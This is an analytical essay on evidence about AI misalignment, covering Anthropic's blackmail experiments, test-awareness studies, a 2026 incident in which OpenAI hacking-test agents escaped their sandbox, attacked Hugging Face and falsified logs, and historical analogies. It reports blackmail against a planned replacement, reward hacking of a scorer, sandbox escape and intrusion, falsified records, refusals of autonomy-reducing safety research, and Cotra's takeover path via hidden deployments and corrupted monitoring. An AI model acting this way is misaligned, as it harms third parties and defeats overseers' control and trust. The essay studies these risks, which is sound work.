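The experiment estimated how often models resort to blackmail in a situation that Anthropic had tuned to make blackmail likely, but not how often such situations arise in real use. Suppose office agents work through 20 million sessions a day and resort to blackmail in half of all comparable situations. If such a situation comes up once in ten million sessions, there will be one case of blackmail a day, but if it comes up once in ten billion, there will be one case in nearly three years. Anthropic knew of no real case when it published the study and did not expect such cases to be common.

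The control runs are less reassuring than they look, because a model that blackmailed people in 3% of ordinary sessions would still have about a 5% chance of completing 100 runs without blackmailing anyone. A 3% rate would be disastrous in a popular product.

The most informative result is that most of the competing models also resorted to blackmail, although Anthropic had not tuned the prompts for them. Claude's blackmail is unsurprising, because Anthropic had searched at length for a scenario that would produce it. The similar results across models suggest a shared cause, such as similar training data or methods, so the 16 models are not 16 independent pieces of evidence.

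### The comparison with talking apes

A month later, *Lessons from a Chimp*, by Summerfield and colleagues, compared research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs in which he begged for an orange. Decades earlier, a horse called Clever Hans had similarly fooled crowds into thinking he could do arithmetic, when he was stamping his hoof in response to his trainer's breathing.

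They found four of the same weaknesses in work on scheming: reliance on anecdotes, missing hypotheses and controls, unclear theory, and exaggerated descriptions. They also warned of bias, because a small, close-knit group that expects AGI soon had written most of the papers. Their main objection to the blackmail study was that its story pushed the model towards one dramatic act, much as Nim's trainers had prompted his signs, so the study could not show whether the model would do the same in a less contrived setting. They added that the researchers had not said how to tell scheming from clumsy obedience when a model has two conflicting goals.

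Summerfield and colleagues also objected to Anthropic's statement that models were "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions". They argued that a language model can play many roles, and that an actor's convincing performance as a gangster does not show how he behaves offstage.

Some of these criticisms fit the blackmail study poorly. Anthropic ran the test a hundred times on each of 16 models, so the evidence is not anecdotal, and the study had a control condition. Summerfield and colleagues accept that not every criticism applies to every paper. They were less fair in saying that the researchers "admit" in supplementary material how far they steered the story. Anthropic explained this in its main text, where it also warned of a "Chekhov's gun" effect, meaning that a model may use the affair just because it is in the story.

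Their demand for a more natural scenario is harder to answer, and later work shows how much the framing matters. In *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026), assigning GPT-4.1 a different role cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 11%. Because a few words can change the rate this much, it is a poor measure of any fixed tendency in the model.

The actor comparison also has a weakness, because an agent may be able to send real emails while playing a part. *OpenAI's o1 tried to avoid being shut down and lied about it*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about a similar staged test, quotes the testers at Apollo Research as saying that a model only role-playing an evil AI could still do real harm. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave a related answer to nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous critic of the story's realism. Zvi Mowshowitz summarises that answer in *Tales of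 Agentic Misalignment* as saying that Anthropic does not want Claude to blackmail anyone, even in an unrealistic situation.

Summerfield and colleagues also replied that a model that is merely capable of scheming is less worrying than one with a tendency to scheme, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. But when Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 not to use anyone's personal affairs as leverage, the blackmail rate fell only from 96% to 37%, so the model was not fully compliant.

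The critics' doubts about motive have held up better. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave the story to four reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. They removed single sentences from that thinking and had the model continue from the same point 100 times. Removing statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" made almost no difference to whether the model went on to blackmail. Removing sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect. At least in those models, the talk of survival seems to have done little to cause the blackmail.

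### Stories about hostile AI

Anthropic later offered its own explanation in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). According to the paper, Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of chats and hardly covered work as an agent with tools. In the blackmail test, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. It treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go. The researchers think it most likely learned what to expect of an AI character from science fiction.

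Anthropic publicly blamed the behavior on internet text "that portrays AI as evil", according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). There is some evidence for this explanation. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Training a model on documents about Claude's intended character, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. These experiments show that stories about well-behaved AIs help, but not that stories about evil AIs caused the problem.

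Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained small language models from scratch on different mixtures of text, then asked the models to choose between a good and a bad action for an AI in thousands of invented situations.

| Training text | Bad choices, situations covered by the added documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
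| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Training text about AI clearly affects a model's choices, but the evidence that hostile stories in particular make models behave worse is weaker. Adding more of these stories had a small effect, which did not extend to other situations, and the filter removed neutral writing about AI as well as hostile writing. After all the models had gone through the same further training, the one given extra hostile stories even did better than the ordinary one. The models were also small and answered multiple-choice questions, a very different task from acting as an agent with access to an email inbox.

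If fiction is part of the cause, the remedy would hardly delay a new model. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding the good examples only in the last tenth of pretraining.

### Later models and the problem of recognising a test

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail test, The Next Web (2026) reports. How much the scores mean depends on how Anthropic trained the models. It trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test, a method that Kutasov and colleagues consider risky because it can stop the tested behaviour without fixing the cause. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those scenarios. Opus 4.5 learned from broader material, including conversations in which the model advises a user who has an ethical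 dilemma. Its zero is better evidence that the cause was fixed, though Anthropic says it cannot rule out harmful behaviour that its tests miss.

The UK AI Security Institute has built more realistic tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 act as research assistants inside a simulated AI company, with chances to sabotage safety research. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage. Two of the Claude models often refused the work openly, for instance when the research would have reduced a model's autonomy.

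A test that finds no misbehaviour means less if the model can detect that it is being tested. On ordinary coding tasks, even the best model could distinguish the institute's simulation from real use only 62% of the time. The models identified the sabotage scenarios as tests much more easily, often because the stakes were unusually high. More realistic simulations cannot fully solve this, because the dangerous situations that testers most want to study are rare in real use.

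Other results support this. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether records of AI conversations came from tests or real use, and measured how often each model rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Four open models did so 78% to 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the leading closed models also scored well above chance. Summerfield and colleagues had criticized earlier work of this kind, arguing that sorting other people's transcripts is different from knowing one's own situation. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a real assessment in which an outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test so often.

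New staged failures have since replaced the old one. In Lynch, Hughes and colleagues' *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with a simulated research project in 11 of 20 runs, while ten of the eleven other models never did so secretly. Gemini also wrote most often that it might be in a test, so models do not always behave better when they suspect one. The researchers had again searched for failures, and they caution against ranking models by the results. They also mention a case outside the laboratory in which an AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer programmer to pressure him into accepting its code.

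### What the study could support

When it appeared, the study was a good reason to test more and to restrict what agents may do. Anthropic recommended human approval for irreversible actions, limits on the information an agent can see, and caution about giving models strongly worded goals. It also wanted developers to disclose how they test for such risks, but it did not call for a general slowdown.

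There was also a case for a slower release. Anthropic had found the blackmail in its own tests of Claude Opus 4 and released the model anyway. That was defensible for ordinary chat, because the failure required an agent with private information and the power to act alone. But a company could reasonably have kept the model out of unsupervised office work until it had a fix, and Anthropic had its first near-zero blackmail scores within months.

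The study gave little support to slowing AI development as a whole, because a determined search for a failure was likely to find one whether or not later systems will be safe. If the chance of finding one was 90% when later systems will be seriously misaligned and 70% when they won't be, then finding one raises a 10% estimate of serious misalignment to 12.5%. The follow-up work gives a better reason to slow down. If models learn to recognise tests faster than evaluators learn to disguise them, evaluators need time to catch up, and perfect scores will not show when they have done so.

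Public use of these experiments went further than the evidence. VentureBeat's *Anthropic study* told readers that the systems "deliberately chose harmful actions", and the forum post about o1 called for a global moratorium, although it also said that the tests did not show o1 to be misaligned. A member of Anthropic's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the blackmail exercise was to have results for policymakers that were "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison 2026). Choosing a memorable example is not dishonest, and Anthropic published the caveats with it. But the affair and the 5 p.m. deadline that made the story memorable also made it unlike ordinary office work. A legislator who remembered only the 96% would have greatly overestimated the risk, and might have missed that a written prohibition still left the blackmail rate at 37%, the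 finding most relevant to a rule on office agents.

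## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had scripted the attack, and its victim was real, whereas the blackmail in Anthropic's experiments harmed only an invented executive. OpenAI was testing how well two models could hack: GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that it never intended to release. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability and ran them in an isolated environment without direct internet access, but they escaped it and then attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July and called it "unprecedented".

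The test, ExploitGym, gives an AI agent a piece of software with a known flaw. The agent must exploit the flaw to reach a hidden piece of text, called the flag, and submit it as proof. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some of those may be impossible. From 8 July OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on the tasks, each supposedly on its own.

OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had set up an improvised message board. In less than a week they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Most of the agents had hopeless tasks. OpenAI wrote in its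 technical report that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 22% that were unsolved, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

The damage was limited. The agents downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some credentials and internal data. According to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the public models that other companies download. Booth (2026) points out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

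### What the agents were after

OpenAI said at first that the models had broken in to get the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues found instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without exploiting the flaw. But they wrongly assumed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject a flag they had obtained improperly, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it.

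Some agents put this shared project ahead of their own tasks and volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail, so the others could learn from the result. Once the attack was under way, more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly joined in. They recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but they joined because they expected it to help the group.

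At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' sample expressed interest in falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, all minor. The agents showed interest in deceiving the scorer and little interest in deceiving people, but a person reading the transcripts would have seen the same false entries.

The investigators behind these findings spent only six days at OpenAI, focused on 7 to 13 July and took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the company has also not published the exact prompt it gave the agents. This gap is important because an instruction to win by any means would make the attack much less surprising.

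### Eight weeks of missed signals

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to similar behaviour in an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff decided they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, after agents overloaded an internal service, OpenAI took the service offline and made repairs. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and the next day agents set up a new message board.

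Hugging Face detected the intrusion, reported it to the police and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data. It did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. By then, agents in further tests had gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's cloud systems.

About eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the shutdown. The Australian government took much longer to respond to Robodebt, but the break-in at Hugging Face took only three days.

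Haste seems to have contributed to the incident. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduces a New York Times report that two employees had told executives months earlier that the company was not monitoring its models properly during tests. According to the employees, executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. OpenAI says that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company could have installed that monitoring before running the tests, but the models would have come out later.

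### A badly contained test

Many security specialists saw the incident as an ordinary containment failure. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the agent had done what it was asked, by cheating, and had "not gone rogue". Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, thought OpenAI should have physically isolated the test. McKerchar (2026), writing for the security company Sophos, called the incident "more of a containment story than an attacker story".

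OpenAI's follow-up experiments support them. When the company ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software of its commercial products, the models were up to 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the task. A second model that OpenAI uses to review risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. If the lack of these safeguards fully explains the incident, the remedy is a better-built test, and slower research would add little.

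Poor containment explains how the agents reached Hugging Face, but not why they carried on. Nobody had asked them to attack another company, and they recognised that they should not. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, said that hacking a third party was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to do the task. Similar behaviour also occurred outside hacking tests. In May, an agent was asked to complete a spreadsheet that referred to online files. It had no internet access, so it tried to break through the restriction.

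Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

### A warning shot, or half of a takeover

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" to the world, Muncaster (2026) reported in Infosecurity Magazine. The company described it as the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation, and expected criminals to use such groups deliberately. It blamed a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that seldom give up, and messages from other agents that diverted them from their tasks.

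The combination may have been rare, but the behaviours behind it were becoming more common. Besides the rise in cheating, OpenAI's review of the prototype's training found more frequent probing of forbidden systems. Unauthorised messages between agents had not become more frequent overall, but serious ones had. OpenAI first treated the incident as a security problem, but by September it was writing, in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. This admission is somewhat more credible because a company has good reason to blame a faulty test instead.

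Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, went further in a personal commentary published the same week. She wrote that, compared with the reward hacking known six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Those earlier cases typically involved a single agent editing a test or opening an answer file. She also doubted that such a clear warning would come again, because later agents could hide their tracks better and companies could play down what they found.

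Some readers took this as a forecast of a takeover within six months. Cotra explained on 30 August that she expects frontier agents to be able, within six months, to set up a "rogue deployment", meaning agents that keep running inside an AI company without its knowledge. To take over, the hidden agents would also have to corrupt the company's monitoring and get newer models to cooperate, then gain control of its operations as staff handed more work to AI. They could seize power by force only after that, once governments and armies depended on the company's systems.

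Cotra's comparison is useful, but her percentage is not really a measurement, because there is no agreed scale for the distance to a takeover and the remaining steps may be much harder than the ones the agents managed. The agents were also not trying to persist. Activity on the board fell sharply on 12 and 13 July, partly because many runs had ended, including those of the agents coordinating the attack. Cotra concedes that the agents put little effort into secrecy or long-term planning. She thinks they could easily have done more if they had wanted to fool human investigators instead of a scorer, which is plausible but untested.

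Others thought the reaction was out of proportion. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that little about the hack was new and asks why this one had such an effect. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, accepts that anxiety about AI is rational but calls ten days of discussion in September "absurd and irresponsible".

### The same misalignment with more capability

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, drew the inference that has mattered most for policy and used it to argue for pacing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepts that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he thinks a more capable group of agents with similar misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. Writing in September 2026, he worries that within 6 to 12 months (by March to September 2027) such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers,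 and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage.

The inference assumes that misalignment stays about the same while capability grows. OpenAI's training records give this some support, since the cheating increased during training. The fault also appeared in more than one model. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model gained administrator access to an OpenAI system, though they used material the earlier agents had left behind.

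There is also evidence on the other side. GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, never exceeded its permissions in the test that OpenAI built after the incident, although OpenAI designed that test around a fault it already knew about. Greater capability could even have prevented this attack. The agents attacked Hugging Face because they overestimated the scorer, and more capable agents might have realised that they could simply submit the flags. They would still have cheated, but without harming anyone outside OpenAI.

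Amodei adds that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at his own company. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which ended in break-ins at three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration left them online, so they did not need to break out of the test environment.

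The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real in all four of its runs and kept attacking. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that its next step would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers it reached gave the year as 2026. The newest, an internal research model, concluded that its target was real and stopped. If this pattern held up, it would suggest that misalignment is declining in newer models rather than staying constant, but Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

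Anthropic judged its incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Amodei is right that models at other companies have broken into real systems, but his own company's investigation only weakly supports the claim that they did so for the same reason.

His forecast also depends on safeguards not improving quickly enough. They have improved since July. OpenAI has tightened the isolation of its tests and expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning. Its safety, security and research teams are now supposed to pause an activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of an alert. Anthropic has added real-time monitoring and stronger isolation, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026).

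It is uncertain whether this is enough. OpenAI's earlier repairs, on 5 and 6 July, lasted about two days. OpenAI claims the new monitoring would have caught the attack, but it already knew what to look for when it made that claim. The monitoring also relies on agents writing down their intentions, which these agents did very openly. One of the investigators, in a post archived by The Code, expects overseeing AI systems and understanding such incidents to get harder.

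The test also differed from ordinary use, since OpenAI's customers do not get models with reduced safeguards and seldom give models impossible hacking tasks with almost unlimited time to think. The hundredfold drop under commercial settings suggests that the July results greatly overstate the danger from released products. But the test conditions were realistic for internal research, and a catastrophe of the kind Amodei describes could begin in a laboratory. Companies train and test their most capable models before adding the protections that customers see, and the agents in July did their damage from inside a test.

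A lasting botnet would also have to keep working after the company shut down the agents that built it. In July the agents depended on OpenAI's computers, and the attack faded as their runs ended. They were also trying to get a passing score, which gives an agent little reason to keep control of millions of hijacked machines. Greater capability alone would not be enough, because the agents would also need a goal that outlasted the test. That would be a worse form of misalignment than the one the investigators found. This objection applies less to Cotra's scenario, because her hidden agents stay on the company's own computers.

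### What came out in September

OpenAI disclosed more of the problem over the summer. In late July the company reported that its models had used four outside accounts during the attack and a few more in other tests. On 7 September, *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026) reported another case, which OpenAI had not made public. By the end of that month the company had notified dozens of third parties, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). In some cases agents had bypassed access controls. In others, which OpenAI calls "agent spam", they had posted on other people's sites and left the owners to clean up. Agents had also sent training and evaluation data to outside services. OpenAI still considers the Hugging Face attack the most severe case.

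ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) records that other AI companies disclosed incidents of their own. The growing list shows that the July attack was not isolated. It is weaker evidence of how often models behave this way, because several companies were searching old records at once, and only Anthropic gave a total number of runs alongside its count.

### How far the incident should move an estimate

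One explanation is that the models simply followed instructions in a leaky test, and the other is that they had learned in training to cheat even when they recognised that they should not. Comparing how probable the evidence is under each explanation can help to tell them apart. The percentages below are guesses.

| Observation | Likely if they only followed instructions | Likely if they had learned to cheat knowingly | Likelihood ratio |
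|---|---|---|---|
| Agents got out of the test environment | 80% | 90% | about 1.1 |
| Agents recognised the attack as out of scope and joined anyway | 20% | 80% | 4 |
| Agents tried to get round restrictions in May on tasks unrelated to hacking | 20% | 60% | 3 |

The escape made the headlines, but it is the least informative of the three observations. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, calls it an open secret that AI developers had long expected such an incident, and an event that both sides expected should change few minds. What the agents wrote during the attack is much better evidence. The observations overlap, so their ratios should not be multiplied together, but even one observation favours the view that these models had learned to cheat knowingly. Publication of the prompt could still change this. If it showed that OpenAI had told the agents to get the flag by any means,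 the 20% in the second row would have to rise.

The incident is weaker evidence about later models than about these ones, since developers now know about the fault and can train against it. Suppose an incident like this was 60% likely if later systems will be seriously misaligned and 30% likely if they will not. A 10% estimate that they will be seriously misaligned would then rise to about 18%. The improvement in GPT-6 Astra lowers the estimate again. If that improvement was 50% likely given serious misalignment later and 70% likely otherwise, the estimate falls to about 14%.

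The attack was largely another case of reward hacking, so someone who had already raised their estimate because reward hacking has persisted since 2016 should raise it less in response to the attack. The dozens of cases disclosed in September add little for the same reason, and many probably come from the same models and training.

All this supports slowing down specifically before a company runs its most capable prototypes with their protections off. OpenAI did slow down this kind of work after the incident. In July it accepted strict controls on its research systems "at the cost of research velocity", and on the 25th it stopped all work on the prototype and the models derived from it.

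## WarGames in 1983 and GPT-2 in 2019: acting on an imagined danger

OpenAI tightened its controls in July 2026 because its agents had broken into a real company. Governments and companies have also acted on dangers that had not yet hurt anyone. One well-known case began with the Hollywood film *WarGames*. In it, a teenager looking for new computer games dials into the main computer of NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, and nearly starts a nuclear war. The film opened on 3 June 1983, and President Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David the next evening.

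The journalist Fred Kaplan describes what happened next in his history of cyber war, *Dark Territory*. The following Wednesday, Reagan was discussing a new missile with cabinet members, military chiefs and 16 members of Congress when he put down his notes, recounted the plot, and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like it could really happen. A week later, Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think". Fifteen months after that, on 17 September 1984, Reagan signed NSDD-145, the first presidential directive on computer security.

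### A question from the film, an answer from the Pentagon

The film prompted Reagan to ask a question, and he had the power to demand an answer, but the film was not good evidence that the answer was yes. That evidence came from Donald Latham, the Pentagon's liaison with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Latham had worked at the NSA and knew how deeply American spies had got into Soviet military communications. Some of the agency's analysts had already concluded that the Soviets could do the same to the United States. NSA technicians had found, for instance, that President Carter's supposedly secure phone calls travelled part of the way by microwave, which Soviet listening posts could pick up. Vessey could answer within a week because others had been collecting the evidence for years.

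The screenwriters of WarGames doubted that a military computer would be open to outside phone lines, so they asked Willis Ware, a RAND Corporation computer scientist who had helped design NORAD's software. He told them that some officers left a port open so they could work from home at weekends. The break-in was therefore one of the more realistic parts of the plot, but someone watching the film at Camp David could not have known which parts came from an expert and which the screenwriters had made up.

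The directive also addressed a different danger from the one in the film. In *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), the White House warned that foreign nations were extensively using technology to exploit electronic systems, and that terrorists and criminals could do the same. It did not mention accidental nuclear war, the danger in the film. The directive required agencies to secure any system that handled classified information and to protect other sensitive systems in proportion to the threat. It also put the director of the NSA in charge of approving security standards.

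### How much of the story is documented

The screening is well documented. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was in the room, recalls in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies* that Nancy Reagan was the first to ask whether the film's events could really happen. In *The Reagan Presidency* (1991), published 25 years before Kaplan's book, the reporter Lou Cannon described Reagan retelling the plot to congressmen. Cannon puts that meeting two days after the screening, rather than four days after, as Kaplan does.

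The account of the exchange with Vessey comes mostly from Kaplan. He drew on interviews with participants and documents from the Reagan Library, according to a passage quoted in The Loop's *‘WarGames’ and cybersecurity’s debt to a hollywood hack* (2016). A review of *Dark Territory* in the Washington Independent Review of Books points out that many of his interview subjects are anonymous, so readers have to trust him on some points.

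The claim that the question led to the directive is the least certain. A draft of the directive in the CIA's files (1983) has a routing slip dated 7 September 1983. The slip records that Ken deGraffenreid, a White House staffer, had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, less than twelve weeks after Reagan asked his question. The slip does not mention the film, but it does record that the draft made a significant change by adding computers to a policy that had covered only telecommunications. One would expect this change if the film had mattered, but by 1983 agencies were buying computers so quickly that officials might have added them anyway.

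In the NSA's internal history, *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, Johnson (1999) attributes the directive to other causes: Soviet interception of American communications, poor security at the Moscow embassy, fear of computer break-ins, and pressure from deGraffenreid and his colleagues. (He also lists the exposure of the Walker spy ring, which cannot be right, because the FBI arrested John Walker eight months after Reagan signed.) The film probably brought the directive forward or widened it, but it is much less likely that such a policy depended on the film.

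### Why a story is not evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the general objection to arguing from films in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). An author has to choose a single course of events, and chooses one that will entertain. The author cannot write that the hero carried a sword with 30% probability and a crowbar with 20%. Yudkowsky cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's observation that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly dies out without warning, however likely that may be compared with a heroic victory over robots. The events in a story are therefore not evidence of how often such events happen. A studio would have made *WarGames* whether or not military computers were secure, so the film gave a viewer who knew nothing of Ware almost no evidence either way (a likelihood ratio of about 1).

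Yudkowsky thinks people treat films as historical cases, though hardly anyone believes they are prophecies. Someone who hears about advanced AI and asks whether it led to nuclear war in *The Terminator* is reasoning as though the war had happened on some other planet. The film also determines which possibility people discuss. Picking out one future among a million takes about 20 bits of evidence, since each bit halves the number that remain. A film supplies none, yet people start as if they already had that evidence, and argue about whether humans could beat the robots without asking why there would be robots to fight.

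Congress came closer to this mistake than Reagan did. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that committees considering the first federal anti-hacking laws watched clips from *WarGames* and heard the film described as a realistic picture of the threat. Those laws led to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, still the main American law on hacking. Hackers were a real problem, but clips from a fictional film are not evidence of how often they broke in or how much damage they did.

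### What fiction can still do

Wei Dai answered Yudkowsky in *Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight* (2010), arguing that a story can give insight even if it gives little evidence. The main kind of insight, he wrote, is a possibility one had never considered but should have taken seriously. A perfect reasoner would already have considered every possibility, but people and governments have limited time and imagination. Ware had published his first warning about networked computers in 1967, and 16 years later it took a film to get the question to a president. One commenter on Dai's post objected that in a sane world serious analysis would do this job, because analysts, unlike storytellers, ask what could happen rather than what would entertain. That is a fair description of how things should work, but the analysis existed in 1983 and the president hadn't asked for it.

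A story can also show how separate parts interact. *WarGames* combined modems that anyone could dial, an open port, and commanders under pressure to automate decisions about nuclear war, each of which was familiar to some specialist. General James Hartinger, who commanded NORAD and met the screenwriters, liked the film's message about keeping people in charge, because he had seen false alarms and the Pentagon kept urging him to speed things up by removing people.

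Fiction can also make a risk respectable to discuss. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, says that the advisers on *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* wanted to reduce the "giggle factor" around asteroid strikes, and that public hearings followed. He calls this the "WarGames Effect". But the advisers intend to persuade, so a film can make an unfounded fear respectable just as easily.

The *WarGames* story is popular partly because the answer to Reagan's question was yes. Bankston says that Reagan also drew on science-fiction writers Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle for his plan to shoot down Soviet missiles from space, and that the administration spent billions on an idea far ahead of the technology. Someone who considered only *WarGames*, which led to a sound inquiry, would overrate fiction as a guide.

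The same caution applies to detailed forecasts written as stories, such as the AI 2027 scenario. It applies only partly to staged laboratory experiments. In the blackmail experiments of 2025, Anthropic wrote the scenario, but the models' responses were real observations.

### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training. The model could continue almost any opening with several paragraphs of fluent text. In the announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, OpenAI worried that people would use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and abuse. It published a smaller version, with about a twelfth of the parameters, and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. The company wrote that it was not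 sure this was the right decision and called it an experiment in how to publish such research.

Nobody had misused GPT-2, so the harm was imaginary in the same sense as the NORAD break-in in WarGames. OpenAI did partly demonstrate the model's writing ability by publishing samples. One was a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, which OpenAI disclosed it had picked from ten tries.

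OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November 2019. By then it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse". It had found people discussing misuse on public forums, but nobody carrying it out. Its partners had found reasons for some concern. In surveys by researchers at Cornell University, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly higher than the next largest version's. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda for their ideologies. OpenAI had also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but did not think this was accurate enough to rely on alone.

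Critics had called the decision a false alarm from the start. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, titled his response *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*. Many researchers thought GPT-2 was a modest advance on published methods, and suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity. They also objected that outsiders could not check claims about a model they did not have. Hugh Zhang argued in the magazine The Gradient that people had learned to distrust photographs because they knew about Photoshop, and would learn to distrust text in the same way if the model were public. In August 2019 two graduate students published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing.

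### Whether a quiet outcome proves the critics right

A precaution can be right even if the danger never appears, as with a fire inspection in a building that does not burn down. Whether it was right depends on how likely and how serious the danger looked beforehand, and on how much harm the precaution itself did. Suppose that in February 2019 there was a 5% chance that the full GPT-2 model would cause a wave of fraud and fake news doing 100 units of harm. If a staged release would have halved that harm, it would have prevented 2.5 units on average. That would have justified the release plan if delaying research did 2 units of harm, even though there was a 95% chance that no wave would have come and critics would have called the precaution a false alarm. But if the chance of a wave was only 2%, a staged release would have prevented 1 unit on average, and the delay was a mistake.

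The outcome is evidence about which of those estimates was better. The quiet months when few people had the full model show very little, because they were likely whether or not it was dangerous. The months after its release in November are a better test. A quiet period then might have been 20% likely if the model was as dangerous as OpenAI feared and 95% likely if it was not. The likelihood ratio is about 0.21, which lowers a 5% estimate of that danger to about 1%. That supports the critics' view of GPT-2 itself, though OpenAI had spent nine months warning people and building a detector, which may have reduced misuse.

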